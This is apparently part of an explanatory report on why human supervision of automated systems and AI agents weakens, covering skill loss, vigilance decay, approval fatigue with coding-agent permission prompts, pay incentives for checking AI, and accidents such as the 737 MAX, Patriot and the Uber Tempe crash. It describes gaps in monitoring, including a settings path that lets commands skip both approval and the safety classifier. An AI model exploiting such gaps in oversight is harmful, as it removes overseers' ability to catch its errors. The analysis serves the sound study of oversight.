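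The paper considers the objection that these effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did when they learned to judge search results. It replies that a search engine returns a page to read, while an agent takes a series of actions that someone has to follow and authorise. It also cites people's own reports of losing focus, and a brain-scan study of people writing essays with AI. It argues that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.

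The difference between a search engine and an agent shows that agents are hard to supervise, but not that supervising them makes people less skilled. Reports of boredom and brain scans of essay writers are only indirect evidence about whether a supervisor will miss more errors next year. The speed at which agents change is a better argument for skill loss, because experience with one version may be a poor guide to how the next one fails. But a newer agent may also make fewer errors for the supervisor to catch.

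Some evidence also supports the objection. The Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss after they stopped using AI, and AccComp's accountants relearned their work, though only after clients complained. People learn to distrust bad search results because they can often recognize them, but a supervisor who never finds out about an error has no reason to change.

A supervisor who regularly reconstructs the work may stay skilled, or even learn from it, so "oversight degrades the overseer" also seems too broad. AccComp's accountants lost their skill while they were submitting reports unread, so their experience is weak evidence about someone who works through the calculations. The programmers who asked for explanations of the AI's code did well on the quiz. But reconstructing the work takes time, and organisations usually buy the machine to save time.

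### Why does nobody notice?

Most organisations measure the work that people and machines produce together. If the machine is good, the results stay good even as the people's own skills decline. Budzyń and colleagues could see a fall in unaided detection only because the trial switched the AI off on some days. A hospital that used the software for every patient would have had no figures on unaided detection.

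Bainbridge pointed out that automatic control can also hide a fault in the plant. For example, if a cooling pump is slowly wearing out, the controller runs it faster to compensate, so the temperature stays normal and the operator sees nothing unusual. When the pump reaches full speed, the temperature suddenly climbs, and the operator has to deal with a fault that has been growing for weeks.

Because the software at AccComp was reliable, the accountants no longer made the mistakes that used to prompt questions from the tax office. Those questions might have exposed their loss of skill, but the accountants took the lack of them as a sign that all was well. The firm had made one employee responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching the others, but it did not require the others to attend outside training, and it did not test what they knew. One accountant recalled paying little attention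 in the internal sessions because the software already handled the rules. The firm as a whole still had the knowledge while the responsible employee stayed, but that employee was unhappy about the decision to drop the software and left soon afterwards.

The managers therefore made that decision without knowing how much of the work only the program could do. When asked to explain a figure, an accountant could say only that it came from the program's report. This surprised the head of the department, who knew the subject well, although anyone could have asked the same question during the previous seven years.

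## Why can a skilled supervisor still not know what the machines are doing?

AccComp's accountants lost their skill over years. A supervisor can lose situation awareness within minutes, with every skill intact.

People who do a job by hand gain situation awareness as they work. A driver who is steering knows roughly how fast the car is going and what is behind it, while a passenger who has been reading has to look up and work it out. Supervisors of automated systems are more like the passenger. When the system fails, they have to find out what is going on before they can act. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem, even though the supervisor may formally be "on the loop" or even "in the loop".

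A heavy workload makes the problem worse, because a supervisor who is busy with one machine cannot watch the others. Giving supervisors less to do does not reliably solve it, because a light workload can also make it worse through boredom and complacency, as Cummings and Mitchell (2008) point out in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. They estimate that a drone in trouble could wait anywhere from seconds to minutes before its operator notices.

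### Watching for something that rarely happens

Between 1948 and 1950, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a clock face in equal steps and report the occasional double step. Their detection rate fell steeply within the first 30 minutes and then stayed low, according to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), an article about AI agents. Recognising a double step takes no training, so they missed signals they understood. A control room is less monotonous than Mackworth's clock, so its operators may stay alert for longer.

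People also tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, perhaps partly because they sensibly want stronger evidence before overruling a machine that is nearly always right. They may also stop searching sooner because they have learned that a quick look is nearly always enough, like a baggage screener who has seen no weapon all month.

A better machine can still let fewer errors through overall, even if its supervisor catches a smaller share of them. Suppose a supervisor catches 80% of errors when 50 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, but only 40% when 10 are wrong. The supervisor then misses 10 errors with the worse machine and 6 with the better one. The better machine is still safer, but the supervisor contributes much less to its safety, catching 4 errors instead of 40.

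### Which mode is it in?

Many machines behave differently in different modes, and mode confusion occurs when the supervisor is wrong about which mode is on. For example, a driver may believe that the cruise control will slow the car for traffic ahead when it is only holding a set speed. Even a driver who knows both modes well and is watching the road may brake late because they expect the car to slow down by itself.

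Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can make a similar mistake with its settings. In manual mode, the agent asks the user before it runs a command, unless the user has already permitted that kind of command. In auto mode, a classifier, which is a separate program, checks each action instead, and the user's broadest permissions, such as one for all Python commands, have no effect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that these permissions apply again when the user leaves auto mode. A user who switches to manual mode to be careful, but has forgotten an old permission for Python commands, could therefore let them run without a prompt or a check by the classifier.

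Displays can reduce mode confusion. In the simulation Cummings and Mitchell used, each drone's symbol changed colour to show what the drone was doing, such as arming a weapon or returning to base. The colour helps only if the operator looks at it and knows what the drone will do next in that mode.

### How many robots can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers estimate the largest number of robots that one person can run with a simple formula:

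number of robots = (time a robot can work unattended ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, explain that dividing the time a robot can work unattended by the time each intervention takes gives the number of other robots a supervisor can attend to while the first one works alone. Adding one for the first robot gives the total. If a robot can work unattended for 9 minutes and each intervention takes 1 minute, the supervisor can handle 10 robots. If a supervisor who does not know the work needs 3 minutes to understand and fix each problem, the total falls to 4.

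Crandall and colleagues define the first number in the formula as the time before a robot's performance drops below an acceptable level. A company chooses that level, so it can assign more robots to each supervisor by accepting worse work.

The second number includes the time it takes to work out what is happening, during which the robot's performance may keep falling. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, allowed 5 seconds for this in a manual intervention of about 38 seconds. If the pilot needed a minute instead, the intervention would take about 93 seconds.

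Ten robots would keep the supervisor busy for the entire shift, and the schedule would work only if their problems arrived one at a time. If problems arise at random and the other nine robots are running when the supervisor starts to help the first, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of the nine will need help within that minute. That robot then has to wait, and more may join the queue. The formula also assumes that the robots are independent, but a lost network connection could stop them all at once.

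Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the time each intervention takes. They include both the wait in the queue and the wait before the supervisor notices that a robot needs help. The table shows the earlier example with an invented average wait of 2 minutes added.

| Supervisor | Unattended time | Intervention | Wait | Most robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the work | 9 min | 1 min | None | 10 |
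| Knows the work | 9 min | 1 min | 2 min | 4 |
| Does not know the work | 9 min | 3 min | None | 4 |
| Does not know the work | 9 min | 3 min | 2 min | 2 |

In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, operators supervised four drones on a mission to destroy air defences. When the prediction included the time drones spent waiting for the operator, the number of drones one person could supervise fell by up to 67%, mainly because operators did not notice that a drone needed them. Even with highly automated drones that needed an operator only for exceptions, the number fell by 36%.

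Cummings and Mitchell also cite research in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. An operator who spends 1 minute in every 10 on each robot is busy 70% of the time with seven robots.

The formula applies less well to AI agents, because an agent that works alone for longer usually leaves more to review. According to jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki that summarises an Anthropic report from February 2026, the longest stretches of work in Claude Code grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. If review time grows in proportion, the user cannot supervise more agents than before.

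### Approval fatigue

An AI agent that asks permission for each action may ask its user dozens or hundreds of times a day. A user who starts approving these requests without reading them has approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, gives an earlier figure of 93%.

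These rates do not show how carefully people read the requests. Most commands are probably harmless, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them too. Users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans. But a user may also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach.

Anthropic tested attention in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. The blocking rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

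This decline is consistent with fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who had already reached 50 requests may have been quick to approve from the start. Fatigue within the session also cannot explain most of the failures, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early in the session. Some may have already been in the habit of approving requests quickly, or may not have recognised the danger. Others may have cared less because the test environment did not contain their own work.

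Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers blocked 6 of the 116 that it missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that interrupt people less, and it did not report how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands in this experiment. Still, the result suggests that a person who approves requests this way adds little protection to a good automatic check.

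Many users had already stopped approving each command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

People also supervise differently as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, and that this rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. According to jc-aiwiki, experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. These changes are compatible, because someone who no longer approves each action has to interrupt the agent to stop it. Experienced users seem to be moving from being in the loop, where they approve each action, to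 being on the loop, where they monitor the agent and intervene when needed.

However, experience may not explain users' greater trust. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), a repost of the Anthropic report, notes that the default settings required approval for every action. Some users may have changed the settings to suit a preference they already had.

People who review an agent's finished code show a similar trend. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents during 2025. Reviewers approved the code in 27.9% of their earliest reviews and 42.4% of their latest. Their average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Over roughly the same period, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so the reviewers had not just become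 more lenient overall.

Yu and colleagues think the fall in comments reflects habit more than justified trust. But better code also needs fewer comments, which weakens this evidence. The agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues did not directly measure whether the agents' code improved. The reviewers may have become careless or correctly learned that the agents deserved more approvals.

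### What would it cost to keep supervisors checking?

Supervisors may also stop checking because the reward is too small for the effort. Suppose a share *e* of outputs are wrong, the supervisor values the time and effort of each check at *c*, and the employer pays a reward only when a check finds an error. Each check earns the supervisor *e* times the reward on average, so the reward must be at least *c*/*e* to make checking worthwhile. If *c* is $1, the reward must be at least $20 when 5% of outputs are wrong and $1,000 when 0.1% are wrong.

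This assumes that a check always finds the error. If a supervisor who does not know the work finds only one error in five, the reward must be five times as large, which is $5,000 in the second case. The supervisor would probably also take longer on each check, which would raise the required reward further.

The employer seldom pays these rewards, so they are less expensive than they sound. For 1,000 outputs, one reward of $1,000 costs the same as 50 rewards of $20. But the supervisor takes on more risk when errors are rare. Someone who checks 1,000 outputs with an error rate of 0.1% has about a 37% chance of finding no errors and earning nothing.

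Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes what Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the human-AI contracting paradox. As AI becomes more reliable, the pay needed to keep people checking it rises so sharply that a company may give up supervision even where supervision would produce the best results.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) generalises Bastani and Cachon's result to employers who, unlike the one in the simple version, pay according to whether the final output is correct. A supervisor who approves everything unread gets paid for every output that the machine got right. Checking increases the supervisor's pay only when the machine is wrong, so the payment per correct output must still be at least *c*/*e*, but the employer now owes it on nearly every output.

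| Share of outputs wrong | Cost of 1,000 checks | Total reward for errors found | Total pay for correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

If an error costs the company $10,000 and 0.1% of outputs are wrong, a $1 check prevents an average loss of $10, so the company should want it. But a company that can pay only for correct outputs would have to pay $1,000 for each one, far more than the check saves. Wharton lists three possible responses: delaying the use of better AI, relying on AI alone and accepting some failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

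More complicated pay schemes might cost less. Yin and colleagues prove that under any scheme based only on the accuracy of the final output, the required pay still grows without limit as the error rate *e* approaches zero. But the minimum they prove grows much more slowly than pay under the simple scheme. For workers who do not mind risk, it grows in proportion to the logarithm of 1/*e*, so it slightly more than doubles when the error rate falls from 5% to 0.1%, while pay under the simple scheme rises fiftyfold. This is only a lower limit, and a practical scheme could cost much more.

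Rewarding workers for the errors they find avoids this result because the employer pays only when the machine was wrong. Yin and colleagues suggest planting errors in a small share of outputs and paying a bonus for each one corrected. If 5% of outputs had planted errors and each check cost $1, a $20 bonus would be enough however rarely the machine made mistakes of its own. They tested the idea on existing data with simulated workers, so they don't yet know whether real workers would learn to recognise the planted errors.

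In one example in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), another economic model, workers make a full effort until the AI reaches a certain level of reliability. They then abruptly reduce their effort, and productivity drops. If real supervisors behave this way, a small improvement in the machine could make them supervise much less.

In all of these models, supervisors choose to give their attention if the pay is high enough. This may explain why a user approves a command without reading it, but it explains Mackworth's results less well, because people may lose concentration even when they are trying to keep it. Better pay would not necessarily prevent this. The models also leave out professional pride and concern for the people whom an error would harm. Wharton argues that professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but this is an assumption of the models, which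 do not test it.

Supervision costs less when people can predict where the machine will fail. Suppose 0.1% of outputs are wrong overall, but all the errors occur in a recognisable 2% of cases, such as handwritten forms. Then 5% of outputs in that group are wrong, and the reward needed for each error found falls from $1,000 to $20. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon describes knowing when to let AI take a task and when to step in as a skill in its own right. A supervisor needs knowledge of the system to do this, and has to update that knowledge whenever the machine changes.

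## How has supervision of robots, vehicles and weapons failed, and who was blamed?

In an experiment, researchers know which errors they planted, and nobody is hurt if a supervisor misses one. After an accident, investigators have to work out what the machine did, what its supervisor knew and whether more knowledge would have helped. The answers, and the consequences for the people nearest to the machine, differ a great deal between accidents with factory robots, airliners, missiles and a driverless car.

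### Robots that seemed to have stopped

An industrial robot often stands still in the middle of its work. It may be switched off, or it may be waiting for a part, a timer or a sensor signal, and these states can look the same from the outside. A worker who climbs in to clear a jam is intervening, which is the last of the four steps of supervision. If the robot was only waiting, clearing the jam may start it.

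*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths in a national register of fatal work injuries, or fewer than two a year. In 32 of them, the robot touched the worker while moving under its own power. At least 24 workers died during maintenance. The records describe the task for 17 of them, and 12 of those were clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

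Layne also describes individual investigations. In one, a robotic platform struck a worker after something accidentally tripped a light sensor. In another, a worker was on top of a robot, looking for maintenance tools, when the injection moulding machine began its automatic cycle. In a third, a worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it restarted and crushed them.

These workers may have known their robots well, but they lacked situation awareness because they did not know what the robot would do next. The standard protection is lockout, in which workers cut the power and lock the switch so that no signal can start the machine. They then do not need to know what would trigger the robot's next move. Lockout is harder to apply when someone has to watch the robot move to find the fault.

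The number of deaths stayed between seven and nine in each period of about five years, while yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot therefore probably fell, although this compares American deaths with worldwide installations. Layne searched the register by keyword, so the count may also miss some deaths.

The register does not show who was to blame, but a jury held the machine's manufacturer responsible for the first US death involving a robot, in 1979. A robot arm that retrieved parts at a car plant struck and killed a worker, Robert Williams, and kept running for 30 minutes before anyone found his body. The jury later ordered the manufacturer to pay his family $10 million.

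### Pilots who did not know about the software

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX to help prevent a stall, in which the wings lose lift because the nose is too high. MCAS could push the nose down without pilot input. It relied on one sensor at a time, and a false reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly during normal flight.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Boeing had left MCAS, the automated system that pushed both planes' noses down, out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew had no way of knowing it existed. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) suggests that Boeing may have broken its own principle of designing for pilots' past training and experience.

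The pilots could have survived without knowing about MCAS. A day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely after cutting power to the motor that moves the tail. But they first had to recognise the problem among several other alarms. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the pilots on all three flights responded differently, and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the unwanted movement, but without the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off.

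The Ethiopian crew knew more than the crew in the first crash, but they crashed too. After the first crash, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS and reminded them to cut the power to the tail motor. The Ethiopian pilots cut the power, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the tail back by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019. Before it returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time the sensors triggered it, and the US regulator required simulator training on it. Boeing's chief executive at first stressed that pilots had not completely followed the procedures. Boeing bore most of the legal consequences, agreeing in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the regulator. Prosecutors charged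 only one Boeing employee, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air defence systems with similar modes. In manual mode, the crew identifies each target. In semi-automatic mode, the system identifies threats and a person decides whether to fire, which puts the human "in the loop". In automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets set criteria unless a person stops it, which puts the human "on the loop".

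During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on radar and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in its semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack.

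Requiring a Patriot crew member to press the button added little protection. The crews knew how to operate the system, but they had trained mostly through rote drills and had little practice judging whether a classification made sense. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default because a crew has very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust it.

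The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the incidents in 2005. It found a chain of human and machine failures and criticised Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software. The board wanted operators to be more involved and have more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

The Navy gave people more of the work. Several qualified sailors on an Aegis ship help identify a radar contact, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty.

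In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis worked correctly and its data showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. The crew were fighting Iranian boats at the time, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship a year earlier.

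Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army's practice favoured the machine and the Navy's favoured human judgment, and that both carry risks. Their evidence about the Navy is less clear than this suggests. The Navy manual appeared three years after the Vincennes disaster, so it cannot show what that crew had learned. It also told sailors to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and the correct signal had not arrived, so a crew that distrusted its equipment could still fire.

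The two disasters also differed in the threat, the time available and the state of the equipment, so they cannot show which service trained its crews better. The Patriot crews needed a way to recognise a wrong classification, while the Vincennes crew needed to absorb correct information they already had. The Navy disciplined nobody on the Vincennes, and the United States later paid the victims' families without accepting legal liability.

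### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera that faced the driver.

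| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | The car detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification switches between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle; the car does not expect her to enter its path |
| 1.5 | The car detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | The car predicts a collision but holds off braking for one second, without an alarm |
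| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the car plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The car detected Herzberg early but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It also did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

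Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms might make the car brake violently. After the delay, the car would brake if it could still avoid a crash without exceeding a set braking limit. Otherwise, it would not brake hard just to make the crash less severe, and Uber relied on the safety driver instead.

Vasquez had completed three weeks of training and had driven this route in autonomous mode 73 times. The training covered the software's limitations and included practice with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. The NTSB concluded that the driver's experience and knowledge of the system were not factors in the crash, so more training on how the car worked would probably not have prevented Herzberg's death.

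Vasquez lacked situation awareness because she was not watching the road. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Records from a streaming service show that a television programme was playing on her phone throughout the trip. But her lawyers said that she was reading work messages on another phone and that the programme was playing on a phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

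Either way, she could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. In a test at the same time of night, a police officer driving the car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The test was easier because the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew someone would be there, but streetlights lit the road and nothing blocked the view.

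Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The driver now had to look away from the road occasionally to use a tablet, and nobody else was in the car to notice if they were distracted.

Uber's cameras could have revealed the problem, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught 18 drivers using phones, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of Vasquez before the crash. She had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award.

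The Volvo also had its own warning and emergency braking systems, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because Volvo's and Uber's radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and found its braking would have avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but independent tests also suggested the braking would have helped.

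The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the car. It also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, overseen its drivers ineffectively and done too little about complacency. Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed.

After the crash, Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. It then put a second person back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. It dropped the one-second delay, and it changed the frequency of its own radars to fix the interference so that Volvo's braking could stay on. In a simulation of the crash, Uber's revised software braked more than four seconds before the point of impact.

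The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to a prosecutor in another county. That prosecutor, Polk (2019), wrote without giving reasons that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, and returned the case. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber reached a settlement with Herzberg's family.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. She pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, in July 2023. Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) imposed three years of supervised probation. The defence told the court that such a crash was bound to happen eventually because Uber had chosen to leave her alone in the car. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road.

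### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, a human operator who had little control over it can take the moral and legal blame. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators switched off pumps that would have cooled the reactor because they thought it had too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, and the reading operators relied on instead was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that started the accident. Early headlines nevertheless attributed the accident to human error, referring to the operators'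 errors and not those of the designers or managers.

The idea also partly explains the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots made the serious mistake of raising the nose when they should have lowered it. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When the pilots lowered the nose, the warning came back, so the design made the right action seem wrong.

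Sometimes the manufacturer is blamed instead of the operator. Elish's example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians could not see that its software had failed, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard of the accidents. Elish therefore expects operators to become moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, widely reported accidents, when people look for someone to blame before they know the causes.

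The Uber crash fits this pattern in some respects. Within days, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. The driver was the only person prosecutors charged, though she had not chosen to switch off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, delay the self-driving system's braking or remove the second employee from the car.

But she did control whether she watched the road, and she could have stopped the car with the brake pedal. She is therefore a weaker example than the operators at Three Mile Island, who acted on a misleading display. She "barely controlled the system" as far as the software was concerned, but that description is less accurate for the last four seconds. The stronger complaint is that the blame was disproportionate, because an individual received a criminal conviction while a company with several documented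 safety failures faced no charge.

Some writers now apply the idea to AI that has no body. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that "human in the loop" shifts liability to users and contractors while AI providers disclaim responsibility for harm. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) gives the example of an emergency worker who is blamed for approving a machine's triage category with no way to check it. This worker has even less control than Vasquez did, because looking more carefully would not reveal the mistake.

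### When is a supervisor negligent?

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) offers a way to distinguish negligent supervisors from those who are moral crumple zones. It divides automation bias according to what the supervisor did with evidence that the machine was wrong.

In weak automation bias, the supervisor relies on the machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, without checking readily accessible evidence. This is plausibly negligence, because the supervisor should have looked. In strong automation bias, the supervisor follows the machine even after looking at contrary evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues see this as a different fault, in which the supervisor gives up the judgment the job requires.

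Both kinds depend on which evidence counts as accessible. Evidence is accessible only if a person with "role-appropriate expertise" could recognise, with proper effort, that it contradicts the machine, not merely because it exists somewhere in the system. If the design or workload makes checking unreasonably hard, the error does not count as automation bias.

Applying these definitions to the accidents gives different verdicts.

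| Supervisor | Was contrary evidence accessible? | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's safety driver | Yes, by looking at the road | Weak automation bias, and negligence |
| Lion Air pilots | They could feel the nose drop, but nobody had told them about MCAS | Not automation bias |
| Patriot crews | Partly, but they had very little time | Unclear; strong bias if they recognised the contradiction |
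| Vincennes crew | Yes, though under extreme stress | Neither kind, because they did not follow the machine |

Accounts of the Patriot case support different verdicts. Jovchevski and colleagues say that operators followed the classification although they had noticed that some of the displays were wrong, which suggests strong automation bias. However, knowing that a display was unreliable did not tell a crew whether a particular target was a friendly aircraft, and waiting to find out could have killed them if it was a missile.

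Even if Vasquez, the Uber driver, was negligent, Uber may also have been negligent in depending on her. The NTSB called long periods of distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and a company that knows this should expect some drivers to stop watching. The distinction between weak and strong bias helps assess only the supervisor's responsibility.

Tesla's experience suggests how predictable the problem is. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 email in which Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, admitted that emails and calls had made him miss exits while using Autopilot, though he knew this was not a recommended use. The US road safety regulator later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a part. It concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 to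 add controls and alerts.

Strong automation bias is harder to establish. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in samples, with and without AI. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's. This improved the result 29 times and made a correct assessment wrong 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues count those 38 cases as automation bias.

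However, the experts did not know in advance which cases would be the 38. If a machine is right 90% of the time and its supervisor 70%, deferring to it is usually sensible even though it will sometimes turn out badly, so a bad outcome alone cannot show that the supervisor was biased. The paper's other example is more convincing because the supervisor has a specific reason to distrust the machine in that case. A loan officer thinks that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy and knows that the scoring system has seen few such people, but still accepts its high-risk score. Knowing more about a system can therefore make a supervisor more blameworthy for following it.

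The phrase "role-appropriate expertise" raises a further problem when supervisors do not understand the work. Suppose a hospital assigns a clerk to approve an AI's triage decisions. A nurse would notice that one patient's symptoms do not fit the category, but the clerk does not. Someone with the right expertise could have seen the evidence, so the definition might count the clerk's approval as weak automation bias. Yet calling the clerk negligent for lacking a nurse's training would be unfair. Whoever gave the clerk the job is more at fault, unless the clerk concealed the lack of training.

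Even a qualified supervisor can be excused if they have too much other work. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) notes that the crew of a self-driving ambulance may have to treat a patient while supervising the driving. A paramedic who is restarting someone's heart cannot reasonably watch the road. The public may still blame the paramedic for a crash. In research the paper cites, people held even the occupants of fully automated cars partly responsible for crashes.

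Designers can influence whether supervisors can take responsibility. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) recommends that interfaces support the conditions for moral responsibility, which include knowing enough about the situation and being able to affect it. The experiment concerned decision support that left supervisors with six, four, two or only one available action, and a supervisor with only one has little to decide.

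### Supervising from a distance

Companies that run driverless taxis have taken the safety driver out of the car and instead use remote assistants, who may be in another city or country. When a Waymo car's software can't determine what to do, it can send an assistant a question, such as whether a road is closed, along with camera images. The assistant answers or suggests a route, and the software continues to control the steering and brakes.

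Remote assistance avoids some of what went wrong in Tempe, because the car alerts assistants when it needs help and they do not have to watch an uneventful road for hours. But they can help only if the car detects the problem. Uber's car predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg, far too late for someone to open a video feed and understand the scene. Remote assistance therefore suits situations where the car can stop and wait, while the software still has to handle sudden dangers.

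In February 2026, Waymo told US Senator Ed Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars. Cruise, a competitor that has since closed its taxi service, reported one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars in 2023.

By the robots-per-person formula, an assistant who needs 30 seconds for each question could handle 43 cars only if each car could go about 21 minutes between questions. Letting any free assistant take the next question helps, but it helps less when many cars need assistance at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark and Waymo's cars sent a surge of requests for confirmation. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they blocked traffic.

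About half of Waymo's assistants worked in the Philippines. The company said they had driving licences and received training in US road rules. This gives them some relevant expertise, but driving in one place does not teach everything about driving in another. US drivers, for example, must usually stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, even if there is room to pass. An assistant who learned this rule only in a course might be slower to notice the lights in a small camera image than someone who grew up with it.

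Local knowledge also includes facts that no general course covers, such as which street floods after heavy rain or how police in one city direct traffic by hand. A company could show these facts on the assistant's screen or send the assistant's questions to someone who knows the city. It could also test assistants on recorded scenes from each city where it operates, which would reveal more about their local knowledge than a driving licence does.

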